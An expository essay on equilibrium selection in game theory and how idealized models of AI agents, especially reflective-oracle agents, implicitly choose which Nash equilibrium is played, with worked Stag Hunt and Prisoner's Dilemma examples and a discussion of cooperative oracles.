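# Equilibrium selection as a hidden assumption in idealized models of interacting AI agents

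## Games with several equilibria and what a model must add to predict play

Game theory models situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Theorists usually predict that the participants will reach an equilibrium, an arrangement in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Many games have several equilibria, so predicting play also requires an assumption about which one the players will reach. The study of this question is called equilibrium selection. Researchers who build idealized models of AI agents, in which the agents reason perfectly or almost perfectly about one another, need such an assumption too, and they can make it without listing it.

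### The basic definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each, which assigns a number to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for results the player prefers. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is just a choice of action. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability, and judge it by its probability-weighted average payoff.

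A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other the player has, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Formally, $u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $a_i$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s utility, $a_i^*$ is that player's equilibrium strategy and $a_{-i}^*$ is the equilibrium strategies of everyone else. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but a game can have more than one.

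A solution concept is a rule that assigns to each game the set of outcomes that count as rational play. The best known is Nash equilibrium. Some Nash equilibria can still be bad for the players, in that they leave room for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt goes back to a story of Rousseau's about hunters who may desert a deer hunt when a hare runs by. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. A stag takes both of them, a hare only one. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, puts these numbers on the story, with the row hunter's payoff first:

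| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. When one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter could go from 0 to 3 by switching to hare, and the hare hunter could go from 3 to 4 by switching to stag.

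There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let *p* be the probability that the other hunter goes for stag. Hunting stag then yields 4*p* on average, while hunting hare always yields 3, so the two are equal when *p* = 3/4. A hunter facing that probability is indifferent between them, so if both hunt stag with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing, which satisfies Nash's definition. At any other value of *p*, one action is strictly better and there is no reason to randomize, so this is the only mixed equilibrium. In it, the hunters catch the stag 9 times in 16 and choose different actions 6 times in 16. Each averages 3, the same as from always hunting hare.

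Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, cite John Harsanyi's result that two-player games have an odd number of equilibria, except in special cases with finely balanced payoffs. That number can be three or more, in which case "the theory alone does not predict which will occur" (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026).

The figure of 3/4 is also the confidence threshold for hunting stag. A hunter who thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to hunt stag should do the same, and a less confident hunter should take the hare. A hunter who has no idea and puts the chance at one half expects only 2 from the stag. Hunters in larger groups need more confidence in each other, a point Skyrms finds in David Hume. If the hunt needs ten people, and each of the other nine turns up independently with probability *q*, stag beats hare only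 when $q^9$ exceeds 3/4, which requires *q* above about 0.97.

Neither hunter in this game benefits from the other's failure. Moving from two hares to a shared stag is a Pareto improvement, and both hunters know it. The only difficulty is that each is unsure what the other will do. Theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, and they have long disagreed about which property should determine the choice between them. Skyrms reports experiments in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. Some groups ended up all hunting stag and others all hunting hare, depending on how many had started out hunting stag.

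### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

The Prisoner's Dilemma looks similar on paper and behaves quite differently:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed. Both players would do better if both cooperated, but each could then gain by defecting. In this game, assuming that the agents play an equilibrium is enough to predict what they will do.

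It stops being complete once the players may meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a probability of 0.6 that another follows, so that the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Skyrms compares a player who always defects with one who uses a Trigger strategy, a form of conditional cooperation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Two Trigger players earn 2 a round, or 5 in all. A defector who meets a Trigger player takes 3 in the opening round and 1 in each of the 1.5 rounds expected after it, for a total of 4.5. The row player's expected totals are:

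| | Other plays Trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Trigger and always defecting are each the best response to themselves. Skyrms allows only these two strategies, but both pairings remain equilibria when the players may use any strategy. A player loses a point each time they cooperate with someone who always defects. A player who defects against Trigger gains one point immediately but loses at least one in every later round, and there are 1.5 later rounds on average. Conditional cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the probability of another round is at least one half.

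So repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Playing Trigger gains half a point if the other player does the same and loses one point otherwise, so it makes sense only if a player thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to play Trigger.

These two equilibria are a small sample. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the general result, the folk theorem, and cites Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's 1986 version. If players care enough about the future, an indefinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for every set of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the worst the others can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that worst payoff is 1, because a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Suppose the row player defects in every third round while the column player always cooperates, and any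 departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. Row averages 7/3 a round and Column 4/3. Column is being exploited, but 4/3 is still better than 1, so Column will keep to the pattern if it cares enough about the future. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium. Unlike the stag hunters, these players disagree about which equilibrium they prefer.

If the players know which round is the last, the extra equilibria disappear, because both will defect in that round, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Caspar Oesterheld, then a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University working on cooperation between AI systems, said that enforcement mechanisms, like an open-ended future, create several equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He added that more opportunities to reach good equilibria often mean more equilibria altogether.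 If he is right, tools that help AI agents cooperate will tend to make their behaviour harder to predict from equilibrium alone.

Brandl and Brandt note that almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, have a single equilibrium, so these games rarely raise the problem of equilibrium selection. A model's success in them is therefore poor evidence about how it will handle a Stag Hunt, which has several equilibria.

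### Two assumptions in one phrase

A model in which agents play an equilibrium assumes that each agent acts on a correct view of what the others will do. When the game has several equilibria and the model predicts one of them, it also assumes that the agents all expect that one.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), a study of systems made up of several language-model agents, separately measures whether the agents' joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium and, if it is, which kind they reached, for example a "Green Transition" or a "Tragedy of the Commons". The two measures can diverge, since agents could reach an equilibrium every time but always end in a "Tragedy of the Commons".

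Even common knowledge of rationality does not ensure that players' choices match. Players have mutual knowledge of rationality when each is rational and knows that the other is. This becomes common knowledge when they also know that they know it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, common knowledge of rationality implies only that players choose strategies that survive a process of elimination. The process removes every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeats on what is left. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection survives. In the Stag Hunt, all four outcomes remain possible because stag is the best response to stag and hare is the best response to hare, so neither strategy is eliminated.

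Rational players can end up in the mismatched outcomes. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will hunt stag, and Bob is certain that Ann will hunt hare. Ann hunts stag, Bob catches a hare, and Ann gets nothing. This is miscoordination, in which each player plays their part of a different equilibrium. Neither made a mistake in reasoning, and neither needs to doubt the other's rationality. Ann can believe that Bob will hunt stag because he expects her to do the same, while Bob can believe that Ann will hunt hare because she expects him to, and these beliefs can be extended through any number of layers of "she thinks that he thinks". Rationality doesn't favour a particular equilibrium when expectations match either, since two hunters who each expect the other to hunt hare are as rational as two who each expect the other to hunt stag.

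Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that two players' conjectures, meaning the probabilities each assigns to the other's possible actions, form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. They also show that the result can fail if any of these conditions is dropped. Knowing another player's conjecture is a demanding condition, but they give an everyday example in which a car buyer may know what the salesman expects, having seen his statistics on how customers bargain.

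Even this much knowledge does not determine which equilibrium is played. Aumann and Brandenburger also observe that for any equilibrium, one can construct beliefs that satisfy their conditions. In the Stag Hunt, as long as each hunter knows what the other believes, the conditions hold if each is certain the other will hunt stag, if each is certain the other will hunt hare, or if each puts the chance that the other will hunt stag at 3/4.

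Brandl and Brandt derive equilibrium without requiring that players know each other to be rational, but their argument also leaves several equilibria possible. They require that a player's plausible actions all be best responses to a single belief, and that these actions stay plausible when the implausible ones are removed. In almost all two-player games, any way of picking out plausible actions that meets these requirements picks the actions used in some Nash equilibrium. But in a coordination game that pays both players 2 for matching on one action, 1 for matching on the other and 0 for a mismatch, all three equilibria meet the requirements. Brandl and Brandt write that which one the players settle on "is a matter of convention."

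Imagining herself in the other player's place may help a player predict the other's choice, but it can leave open which equilibrium to expect. The approach is appealing for AI agents that run the same program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal version by Hans Jørgen Jacobsen, in which a player reasons rationally from both positions and assumes that her opponent is like her. Her choice and her expectation then form a Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, though, she can reach "stag, because the other hunts stag" or "hare, because the other hunts hare" by equally good reasoning. Two players reasoning separately may settle on different equilibria, so something else must lead them to expect the same one.

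### How the choice becomes hidden

To predict play in a game with several equilibria, a model needs a selection device, the part that determines which equilibrium the agents play. Among people, custom and precedent often select the equilibrium, and a theorist describing people can simply cite them. Oesterheld argued that AI designers can't do the same. They have to choose a learning scheme or some other procedure, and that choice helps determine the equilibrium whether or not anyone thinks of it as equilibrium selection.

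A selection assumption is hidden when the device that selects the equilibrium is presented as a technical convenience, used to guarantee a unique answer or let a computation finish, even though the result depends on which equilibrium it selects. The device may be an oracle (an idealized source of predictions) that all the agents consult, a common prior (the beliefs they all start from), a tie-breaking rule, a learning rule, or the choice of a solution concept or of the solver that computes it.

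Using a selection procedure is not a flaw in itself, and some authors say openly that they do it. *General Social Agents* (2025) used Nash predictions as a benchmark for play in 1,500 games, considering only symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy. Many of the games had several such equilibria, so the authors applied a modified version of a selection procedure by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. It selected the payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 games and the risk-dominant one in 1,026. In about nine games in ten, then, the prediction depended on the selection procedure as well as on Nash's definition. Because the paper discloses this, readers can ask what a different procedure would have predicted.

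In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) reviewed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They complain that papers tend to present whole algorithms without making clear which modelling choice each part embodies. Readers of such papers can easily miss a step that happens to select an equilibrium.

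A model can build in equilibrium selection simply by running one computation for all the agents instead of one for each. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a planning method for moving agents with incomplete information. In its "shared brain" setting, the program computes one equilibrium and gives each agent its part. In the "separate brain" setting, which the paper describes as more realistic, each agent runs the computation alone. In one chase in this setting, the pursuer finds an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader finds one in which it turns left, so each plans around a move the other will not make. If the paper had reported only the shared setting, readers would have seen the agents' plans fit together every time, with no sign that the single computation was responsible.

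## The shared reflective oracle in one-shot games

The "shared brain" has an idealized counterpart in the theory of agents that predict each other perfectly. The agents are separate programs that all consult one reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult it. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved that agents built around such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium when they meet in a one-shot game. If the game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play.

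### Why ordinary programs cannot predict each other

In Matching Pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. Suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on forever, so neither reaches a decision.

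A better method of prediction would not help. Ann's program is deterministic, so it must always play heads or always play tails. Suppose it plays heads. Bob's program predicts this and plays tails. Ann's program predicts that and plays tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that it plays tails leads to a similar contradiction. The two programs therefore can't both predict perfectly and act on their predictions, however much computing power they have. A halting oracle, a device that determines whether an ordinary program ever finishes, doesn't solve the problem either, because a program with one can't in general predict an opponent that also has one.

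Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by allowing mixed strategies. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players choose heads with probability 1/2, and neither can exploit the other. But the modeller has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, as a special kind of object. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat other agents as an ordinary part of their environment, like rocks and clouds, and still reason about them perfectly.

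### What the oracle answers

A question to the oracle consists of a program *M* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may flip coins, and it may consult the oracle. Write $O(M,p)$ for the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The oracle is reflective if, for every program *M* that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1,

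$$P(M^O = 1) > p \implies O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M^O = 1) < p \implies O(M,p) = 0.$$

The superscript in $M^O$ means that *M* runs with access to the same oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random with any odds. It randomizes independently on each call, even when two programs make the same query. Otherwise Bob could repeat Ann's query in Matching Pennies, get the same answer, and win every time.

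The definition is consistent because it lets the oracle randomize. Consider a liar program *L* that queries the oracle on whether *L* will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer, so that $L = 1 - O(L, 1/2)$. If the oracle always answered yes, *L* would always output 0 and the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, *L* would always output 1 and the answer would again be wrong. But if it answers yes with probability 1/2, *L* outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows a random answer when the probability equals the threshold. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer the liar's query yes with probability 1/2.

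The program $T = O(T, 1/2)$ outputs the oracle's answer unchanged. If the oracle always answers yes, *T* always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering no is also correct, because *T* then always outputs 0. Answering yes half the time works too, but no other probability does. If the oracle answered yes 70 percent of the time, for example, *T* would output 1 with probability 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the oracle should have answered yes every time. Each of the three correct answers is a fixed point, a prediction that comes true when the program acts on it, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another. The AI Alignment Forum post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* uses this program to illustrate that reflective oracles can differ from one another.

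### From one question to Nash equilibrium

The agents in Fallenstein and colleagues' paper make their decisions by asking the oracle a single question. Take an agent that must choose between action 0 and action 1. It has a utility function *u* with values between 0 and 1, and a world model $W(a)$, a program that simulates what would happen if the agent took action *a*. The agent can't estimate its prospects by running the simulation many times, because the simulated world may contain other agents who are doing the same. Instead it constructs a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

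$$\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}.$$

Adding 1 to the difference in utility, which may be negative, and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability, with the break-even point at 1/2. If the world model is itself random, the probability is the expected value of this expression. The agent's whole decision procedure is $A = O(E, 1/2)$. The agent asks the oracle whether *E* is more likely than not to output 1, and takes the action whose number matches the answer.

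Suppose that action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15, and that utility is the payment divided by 20. Then *E* outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the \$20. If both actions paid the same, the probability would be exactly 1/2, and the oracle could give either answer, both of which would be optimal. With three or more actions, the agent compares two of them, then compares the better one with the next, and so on.

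This reasoning gives the paper's Theorem 3.1. The oracle is reflective on the question (*E*, 1/2) if and only if the agent's choice maximizes its expected utility. The agent judges an action by what it would cause and does not treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

The same construction works when the world contains several such agents. Agent *i* has its own program $E_i$, whose world model includes the other agents. Simulating them doesn't cause an infinite loop, because each simulated agent makes only one call to the oracle, which answers without running anything. Let $s_i$ be the probability that agent *i* takes action 1. By Theorem 4.1, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the questions $(E_i, 1/2)$. The proof applies Theorem 3.1 to each agent, since the oracle is reflective on an agent's question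 exactly when that agent plays a best response to the others. In a mixed equilibrium, the randomness comes from the oracle's answers at the threshold.

The theorem also has a converse, which matters more for equilibrium selection. For every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, including equilibria that are bad for the players, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The construction starts by setting the oracle's answers to the agents' own questions to the equilibrium probabilities. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to any set of questions and still find answers to all the remaining questions that satisfy the definition of reflectivity. By Theorem 4.1, the fixed answers also satisfy it because they form an equilibrium, so the whole oracle is reflective.

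### The Stag Hunt's three valid oracles

The oracle construction needs utilities between 0 and 1, so we divide the payoffs of the Stag Hunt above by 4. Hunting stag together is then worth 1, hunting hare 3/4, and hunting stag alone 0.

Let action 1 be stag and action 0 be hare, and let *s* be the probability that the other hunter goes for stag. Hunting stag has an expected utility of *s*, and hunting hare has a utility of 3/4. So *E* outputs 1 with probability

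$$\frac{s - 3/4 + 1}{2} = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{8},$$

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when *s* exceeds 3/4, the confidence threshold found earlier. The oracle must answer "stag" above that threshold and "hare" below it. But the other hunter's probability is itself set by the oracle's answer to the other hunter's question. If the oracle treats both hunters alike, some of the possibilities are:

| Probability of answering "stag" to each hunter | Probability that *E* outputs 1 | What reflectivity requires | Valid? |
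|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | "stag" | Yes |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | Either answer | Yes |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | "hare" | No |
| 0 | 1/8 | "hare" | Yes |

An oracle that always answers "stag" to one hunter and "hare" to the other is invalid, because a hunter whose partner is certain to go for hare must be told "hare". Checking the remaining combinations shows that only the three in the table are valid, and these match the three Nash equilibria.

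In the mixed case, the oracle must answer "stag" to each player with probability 3/4 to keep the other player's question at its threshold. Ann's two actions are equally good, so any odds would be consistent with her own question. But if the oracle answered "stag" to her with probability 0.6, Bob's question would no longer be at its threshold, and the oracle would have to answer "hare" to him with certainty.

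The game and the agents' code, utilities and world models are the same in all three cases, so someone who inspected every line of both programs could not tell which equilibrium to expect.

In other games, every reflective oracle produces the same behaviour. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma above, with the payoffs divided by 3 and action 1 as defection, *E* outputs 1 with probability 2/3 whatever the other player does, so every reflective oracle must answer "defect". In Matching Pennies, every reflective oracle must answer each player at random with equal odds. A modeller who tried the construction only on these two games might reasonably conclude that the choice of oracle doesn't matter.

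The average of two valid oracles can be invalid. For example, averaging the oracle that always answers "stag" with the one that always answers "hare" gives the oracle in the table's third row, which is invalid. The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* avoids this problem by drawing all the oracle's answers together from a joint distribution, so a single coin flip can determine whether both hunters go after the stag or both go after hares. This variant yields correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by disobeying a recommendation drawn from a joint distribution. These include all the Nash equilibria, so the set of possible outcomes grows.

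### What the existence proofs settle

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also a standard tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist. They consider every possible oracle, including those that answer incorrectly, and assign to each the set of oracles that would answer correctly about programs using it. An oracle is reflective when it belongs to the set assigned to it. In the Stag Hunt, for example, an oracle that answers "stag" half the time is not reflective, because the correct answer about both hunters using it would be "hare". An oracle that always answers "hare" is reflective, since that answer is correct about hunters who use it.

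Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one such oracle exists, provided that the space of possible behaviours and the assigned sets meet certain geometric conditions. It does not determine how many fixed points there are or provide a way to choose one. A modeller could add a procedure, absent from the proof, that starts from a proposal and corrects it step by step. In the Stag Hunt, this procedure would lead to hare from any shared starting probability of hunting stag below 3/4, and to stag from any above. The equilibrium would then depend on the starting point, which the theorem does not specify.

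A single oracle also has to answer for every game at once, and its choices need not follow a sensible pattern across games. Suppose the hare is worth *h* instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay at 4 and 0. If *h* is negative, stag is the only equilibrium, and if *h* is above 4, hare is the only one. In between, both are equilibria, and so is the mixture in which each hunter goes for stag with probability *h*/4. As *h* rises, an oracle's answer must at some point change from "stag" to "hare". It can't change gradually through the mixed equilibrium, because the probability of stag there rises with *h* when it would need to fall. So there must be two nearly identical games in which the same agents behave quite differently. More generally, *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* notes that no continuous rule maps the numbers in a set of programs to a reflective oracle for them.

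The definition doesn't determine where the jump falls, or guarantee that there is only one. The modeller can fix the answers for each game separately and then complete the oracle, so a valid oracle could answer "stag" when the hare is worth 3 and "hare" when it is worth 2.99, even though lowering the hare's value makes stag more attractive. It could even pick different equilibria for two copies of the same game whose programs differ only in an irrelevant line of code.

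Leike and colleagues replaced this non-constructive proof with a procedure that builds a particular oracle. Their oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce successive answers that converge to the oracle's, although it doesn't indicate when an answer is close enough. The procedure lists all possible questions in a fixed order. At stage *k* it has a table of answers to the first *k* questions, each a probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps each, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether the results contradict any entry. If they don't, it moves on to stage *k* + 1, adding a question and refining the earlier answers slightly. If no extension passes the test, it backtracks. Because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of successive tables passes every test. Each stage has only finitely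 many tables to try, so the procedure eventually stops backtracking over any given entry, and further refinements of that entry converge to a definite value.

When several extensions pass the test, the instruction is to "pick one". A working version needs a rule for picking, and that rule can determine the outcome of the Stag Hunt. Suppose the hunters' two questions come first on the list and the program tries the lowest probabilities first. It enters 0 for both and never reaches a contradiction, so the hunters take hares. If it tries the highest probabilities first, they hunt the stag. They also hunt the stag if it tries the lowest first but the modeller has numbered hare as 1 and stag as 0.

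The order of the list also matters. Suppose an earlier question is whether Ann is more likely than not to hunt hare. A program that tries low probabilities first will answer no, which rules out the hare equilibrium before the program reaches the hunters' own questions. So the construction settles which equilibrium the agents play through the numbering of actions and questions, which has nothing to do with what the hunters want or know.

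Fallenstein and colleagues describe another constructive method for finite sets of questions that meet certain conditions. They turn the questions into a game, with extra players who keep the probabilities consistent, and use any suitable algorithm to find an equilibrium, which gives the oracle's answers. If the game has several equilibria, the oracle depends on which one the algorithm finds.

Participants in a May 2015 workshop, including Taylor, made one early attempt to restrict the set of oracles. According to the *MIRIx Stanford report*, they considered adding a little noise to the programs' calls and keeping only those oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs as the noise disappears. This follows trembling-hand perfection, an existing idea in game theory that requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes. It eliminates some fragile equilibria. If two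 players each receive 1 when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, but any chance that the other will choose A by mistake makes A the better choice. All three equilibria of the Stag Hunt survive, however. A hunter who is almost certain that the other will hunt stag should still hunt stag, and the same goes for hare. The mixed equilibrium survives because it already gives both actions positive probability.

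### A choice "outsourced to the oracle"

The issue came up before the paper appeared. *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, described a forerunner of the reflective oracle that answered questions about mathematical sentences. Christiano suggested in the comments that computer scientists would find a version about programs easier to follow. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked whether the different consistent versions of the oracle corresponded to different methods of equilibrium selection, and whether bargaining problems such as the ultimatum game were therefore being "outsourced" to it.

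Benya_Fallenstein agreed that "the question of what equilibrium gets played gets outsourced to the oracle", but added that many versions of the oracle correspond to the same equilibrium, because each also contains information about much besides this game. Two oracles may both lead the hunters to choose stag but disagree about some other game. Benya_Fallenstein was also reluctant to equate an oracle with a method of selecting equilibria. If one method picks the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, another picks the one listed first, and both pick stag here, the oracle's answers about this game are the same either way, so they don't show which method was used.

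In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium outcome, because the responder's strategy may be to refuse any smaller share. The proposer therefore keeps nearly everything under one valid oracle, and the responder gets nearly everything under another. In the Stag Hunt, players who both prefer the stag might at least agree on which oracle they want. The proposer and the responder would not, so whoever specified the oracle would have decided how the money is divided.

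### Two hunters with different oracles

Now suppose that Ann consults an oracle that answers "stag" and Bob consults one that answers "hare". Both oracles satisfy the definition. Ann hunts stag and Bob takes a hare, so they miscoordinate even though each followed the procedure that maximizes utility according to Theorem 3.1.

The formalism can't express this situation. Every program in it runs with the same *O*, so when Ann's world model simulates Bob, the simulated Bob consults Ann's oracle. Her oracle is right about the simulated Bob, since a Bob who consulted it would hunt stag. But the real Bob consults something else, and Ann can't ask her oracle about him. The case is therefore not a counterexample to Theorem 4.1, which assumes a single oracle, but it shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on that assumption.

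Two teams working independently could easily build such a pair of oracles. If both used the limit-computable construction, but one team's program tried low probabilities first and the other's tried high ones first, each team would have a valid oracle and would see perfect coordination in tests among its own agents.

One possible repair is to let programs consult either oracle and to require both oracles to be correct about all such programs. Ann's oracle must then be correct about Bob, who consults the other oracle, and Bob's must be correct about Ann. Two such oracles can disagree only when a probability equals the threshold or a program might never halt, and the argument for Theorem 4.1 still works. This restores coordination, but only because the repair makes the two oracles parts of one fixed point. The agents need to share a fixed point, but they can do so through either one oracle or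 two.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, ran into a related difficulty when they extended the theory to players with different sets of actions. Separate oracles for each set would have needed to answer questions about one another, so they built a single oracle that handles all the sets. They also describe the selection device more plainly than most papers do, writing that the reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other.

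### How far the "foundation" defence reaches

One can object that none of this is a fault in the 2015 paper. Its subtitle describes it as a foundation for classical game theory, which doesn't predict which equilibrium of the Stag Hunt people will play. A foundation that did would go beyond what the theory claims. Fallenstein and colleagues also hid nothing, since they say in their introduction that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it.

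This defence succeeds for the theorems as stated, because they hold for every reflective oracle and so don't depend on which one the modeller has in mind. The paper's main achievement also stands. It describes agents that reason perfectly about a world containing their equals, without loops or contradictions, and without giving players a special status in the description of that world.

It is less clear how much the foundation explains. Theorem 4.1 is an "if and only if" statement, so for agents of this kind, the oracle being reflective on their questions is equivalent to their playing an equilibrium. The definition of a reflective oracle mentions no players, payoffs or games. It only requires correct answers about programs, and equilibrium follows when some of those programs are agents. This seems to answer the objection that the proof assumes its conclusion, to the extent that correct prediction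 is a more basic assumption than equilibrium. But the oracle also supplies matching expectations, which real agents would have to get from somewhere. In Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, described above, the players must know each other's conjectures. Here the oracle takes the place of that knowledge, and the paper doesn't try to explain how separate agents might acquire it.

The defence does not automatically apply to work that builds on the paper. Leike and colleagues introduce their agents with "Fix *O* to be a reflective oracle", and everything that follows is relative to that *O*. Their theorems also hold for any choice of oracle. Later models of learning agents still use the same device. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for agents that form consistent predictions of one another.

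The same agents and proofs are compatible with an oracle that answers "stag" and with one that answers "hare", so they don't determine which outcome occurs. Someone might use the first oracle to argue that perfectly rational agents would hunt the stag because they can predict each other, but the second supports the opposite conclusion equally well. To predict a particular outcome, the modeller has to restrict the set of oracles, as in proposals for "cooperative" oracles, and justify that restriction on its own merits.

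## Rules that choose among fixed points: cooperative oracles and programs that read each other

Suppose Ann and Bob play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each uses a reflective oracle to cooperate with the same probability as the other, rather than to maximize their own payoff. If Ann cooperates with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*, their code requires only that *p* = *q*. They may both always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate with any probability in between. With the payoffs used above (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), a shared probability *p* gives each of them 1 + *p* on average. Both do best at *p* = 1, but nothing in their programs selects that value.

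A small change to one program leaves mutual defection as the only fixed point. Suppose Bob cooperates with a probability one percentage point lower than Ann's, or zero if that would be negative. Because Ann matches Bob's probability, the two rules are consistent only when both probabilities are zero.

### A Pareto condition on oracles

Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon proposed building the choice into the oracle. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that satisfies a version of Pareto optimality. The players' programs still run as written and the oracle answers correctly about them, so this condition matters only when there are several fixed points. The condition makes the matching players above cooperate with certainty. For the best-responding agents of the previous section, whose fixed points are the Nash equilibria, it selects the equilibrium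 in which both hunt stag in the Stag Hunt. It can't make them cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only fixed point.

Ordinary Pareto optimality would not help choose among reflective oracles, because every reflective oracle is Pareto-optimal. A reflective oracle answers queries about every program, and for every program with a utility function there is another with the negative of that function, so any change that helps one hurts the other. Even a single spectator can cause this problem. If a jailer wants the two prisoners to serve as much time as possible, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation makes the jailer worse off, so it is no longer a Pareto improvement.

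The repair is to stratify the condition by who depends on whom. In the version that the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor later worked out, a player depends on another if their strategy or utility program queries the oracle about the other, directly or through a chain of such queries. One oracle is then a stratified Pareto improvement on another for player *i* if:

- player *i* gets strictly more utility;
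- every player on whom *i* depends gets at least as much as before;
- every player who does not depend on *i* gets exactly the same as before.

The jailer depends on the prisoners, but they don't depend on the jailer. The move to mutual cooperation therefore counts as an improvement for each prisoner, even if it harms the jailer. The move back doesn't count as an improvement for the jailer, because it harms players on whom the jailer depends. The third condition prevents an oracle from improving a Stag Hunt in a way that harms players in a separate game. One reader objected that the second and third conditions together bring back ordinary Pareto improvement, but these conditions leave out spectators, who depend on a game without influencing it.

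For an infinite chain of players, there may be no oracle that is stratified Pareto-optimal for all of them at once, so Diffractor's existence theorem also accepts limits of optimal oracles. Such a limit need not itself be optimal. In one example, each optimal oracle has a first player who outputs 1, but that player is further down the chain in each successive oracle, so in the limit nobody outputs 1. For finite groups of players who refer only to one another, the theorem guarantees an optimal oracle.

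### What a cooperative oracle leaves open

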